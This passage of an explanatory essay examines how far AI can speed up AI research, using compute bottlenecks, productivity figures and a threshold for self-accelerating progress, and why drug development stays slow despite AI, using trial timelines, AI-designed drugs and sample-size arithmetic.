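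Neither estimate is reliable. There were only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research computing was always one third of training computing. The results would be the same for any other constant ratio, but a constant ratio implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. That is a serious problem for an estimate of how companies choose that number. With another way of calculating computing prices, the higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. A σ below 1 puts a ceiling on what labour can achieve, but with the weights in the table, this ceiling would be more than 10,000 times the original research effort.

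The right way to count depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If they can tell how a method will work at full size from an experiment a thousandth as large, they can run a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage such as this would not remove the bottleneck. To remove it, an AI would have to keep getting better at predicting from small experiments as the largest models grew.

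Researchers can already make some predictions from very small models, according to Chan and colleagues, but they may learn little from low-compute experiments about what works at the largest scales. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for the largest. Some discoveries are therefore worth much less to a company that cannot afford large models.

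Extra researchers may also repeat one another's work. Trammell explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that a second factory can double the output of goods, but a second team that makes the same discovery adds almost nothing. Thousands of copies of one model are particularly at risk of this because they may all propose the same experiment.

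### How much AI has sped up AI research

By May 2026, AI was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic approved, up from a few percent at the start of 2025, according to company figures cited by Chan and colleagues. By August, AI was also completing 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision. But in September, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling in its rate of progress that it could attribute to AI.

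These findings are compatible because writing code is only part of the work. If coding took 40 percent of a project's time, eliminating that time would make the project 1.7 times faster. If waiting for experiments took more than a third of the time, making everything else four times faster would still not double the pace.

The size of the gain also depends on what people measure. Cunningham and colleagues report that the lines of code Anthropic merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's own staff estimated their productivity gain at about fourfold, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Technical workers in a wider survey by the research group METR reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times. None of these figures measures how much faster the models improved.

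Cunningham and colleagues asked how large the gain would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without any growth in computing or staff. Their test multiplies three numbers, and progress accelerates if the product is more than 1:

1. The first is how much faster methods improve when research effort grows. Each year, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability fell to about a third, while research effort roughly tripled, so they set this number to 1.
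2. The second is how much research effort increases when models improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.
3. The third is how much the score rises when methods become more efficient. Past models suggest a value of about 6.5.

Each point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent, since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7 and 16 more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported built up evenly over those 16 points, each point added about 9 percent, since 1.09^16 is about 4. At 15 percent per point, the gain would have been roughly tenfold.

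The true figure was probably below 9 percent over that period, because the staff were estimating their own productivity, and research effort also includes experiments, which don't speed up when people do. But 9 percent is an average, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did.

The 15 percent threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate in which the computing needed falls to a tenth each year instead of a third. If research effort still only triples, the threshold drops to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent figure. But research effort may have grown faster too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress was probably not yet accelerating by itself but might begin to soon. They add that nobody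 can do the calculation properly until companies publish how they divide their spending among staff, experiments and running AI models.

Chan and colleagues cite a more optimistic estimate of what would happen after AI took over all AI research. If past returns to research effort continued and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months, so a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks. A three-month training run would have to become much shorter or unnecessary, and whether that is possible is one of the questions the estimate leaves out.

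### Drug trials

An AI company that waits too long for experiments can rent more chips. Drug developers can recruit more patients, but they cannot make a disease progress faster. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a US industry group, published these averages for 2011 to 2020:

| Stage | Purpose | Average time | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | safety in a small group | 2.3 years | 52% |
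| Phase 2 | first signs of benefit | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | benefits and harms in a large group | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulator's review | approval | 1.3 years | 91% |

The whole process took 10.5 years, and only about 8 percent of the drugs that entered phase 1 reached the market. If better judgement doubled the share that passed phase 2, companies would have to test about 6 drugs for each approval instead of 13. That would save a lot of money and many years of work on drugs that fail, but a successful drug would still take just as long unless the trials became shorter.

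AI may already have improved the choice of molecules. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted trial results for drugs that AI had helped discover, and found that 80 to 90 percent had passed phase 1. Four of ten had passed phase 2, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 12 to 74 percent. The count suggests that AI helps design safe molecules, but it can't show whether AI is better at finding molecules that treat a disease.

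Later trials have been encouraging. In June 2025 Insilico Medicine published results for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico had used AI to help choose both the drug and the protein it acts on. Over 12 weeks, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 on a placebo. But the trial had only 71 patients, divided among four groups. In December 2025 the drug company Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, had succeeded in two phase 3 trials. Its designers relied heavily on physical simulations as well as machine learning, so people disagree about whether to call it an AI-designed drug.

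A better drug can also shorten its own trial. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need large groups to detect the benefit. Under a common rule, each group needs about 16/d² patients, where d is the benefit divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients normally vary. Making a drug four times as effective, so that d rises from 0.2 to 0.8, cuts each group from about 400 patients to 25.

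His example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months, though he thinks two would have been enough. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within two days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public, so faster thinking could have saved almost no time at that stage. The vaccines worked very well, which made their benefit easy to detect in trials. The virus was also spreading quickly, so within months enough volunteers had caught it to show a difference between the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups. A trial of an equally good vaccine against a rare disease would take much longer.

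Finding rare side effects requires many patients. If a drug harms one person in 10,000, about 30,000 people have to take it for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. Doctors can treat those people at the same time if enough volunteer, but if the harm takes ten years to appear, they still have to wait ten years to see it.

The same delay affects drugs against ageing, whose benefits may take decades to appear. Amodei hopes that researchers will find biomarkers, such as substances in the blood, that show much sooner whether ageing has slowed. Blood samples that hospitals stored decades ago can show which biomarkers predicted an early death, but not whether a new drug that improves a biomarker also makes people live longer. Researchers would have to check that by following people who take the drug.
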